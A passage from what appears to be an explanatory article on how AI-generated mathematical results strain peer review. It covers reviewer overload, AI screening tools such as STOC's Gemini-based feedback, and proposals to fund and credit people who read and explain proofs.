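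The shortage also makes the checks less reliable. If the reviewers in the earlier example were overworked, they might still pass 80% of true claims but pass 10% of false ones instead of 1%. They would then accept 80 true claims and 90 false ones, and the chance that an accepted claim is true would fall from 90% to 47%. More submissions from people who can't judge their own results would lower that chance further by reducing *p*.

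AI can save some of this effort. Before its 2026 meeting, STOC offered authors comments from a tool based on Google's Gemini to help them find technical mistakes, as STOC's *Experimental Program* describes. Tao suggests that journals could use similar tools to screen out papers with missing citations or incoherent explanations, as they already do for plagiarism, but he doesn't think these tools can replace human referees. A tool that runs on the same model the author used would also be prone to missing that model's mistakes.

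The other remedy is to reward people for reading and explaining. Referees usually work without pay or much credit. AGMAI wants AI companies to help pay for understanding their results, with existing non-profit institutions deciding who gets the money so that the companies can't steer the research. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving new and compelling explanations of results the kind of academic credit traditionally given for proofs. That would help most with proofs like that of the Riemann hypothesis, which computers have checked but people have barely begun to understand.
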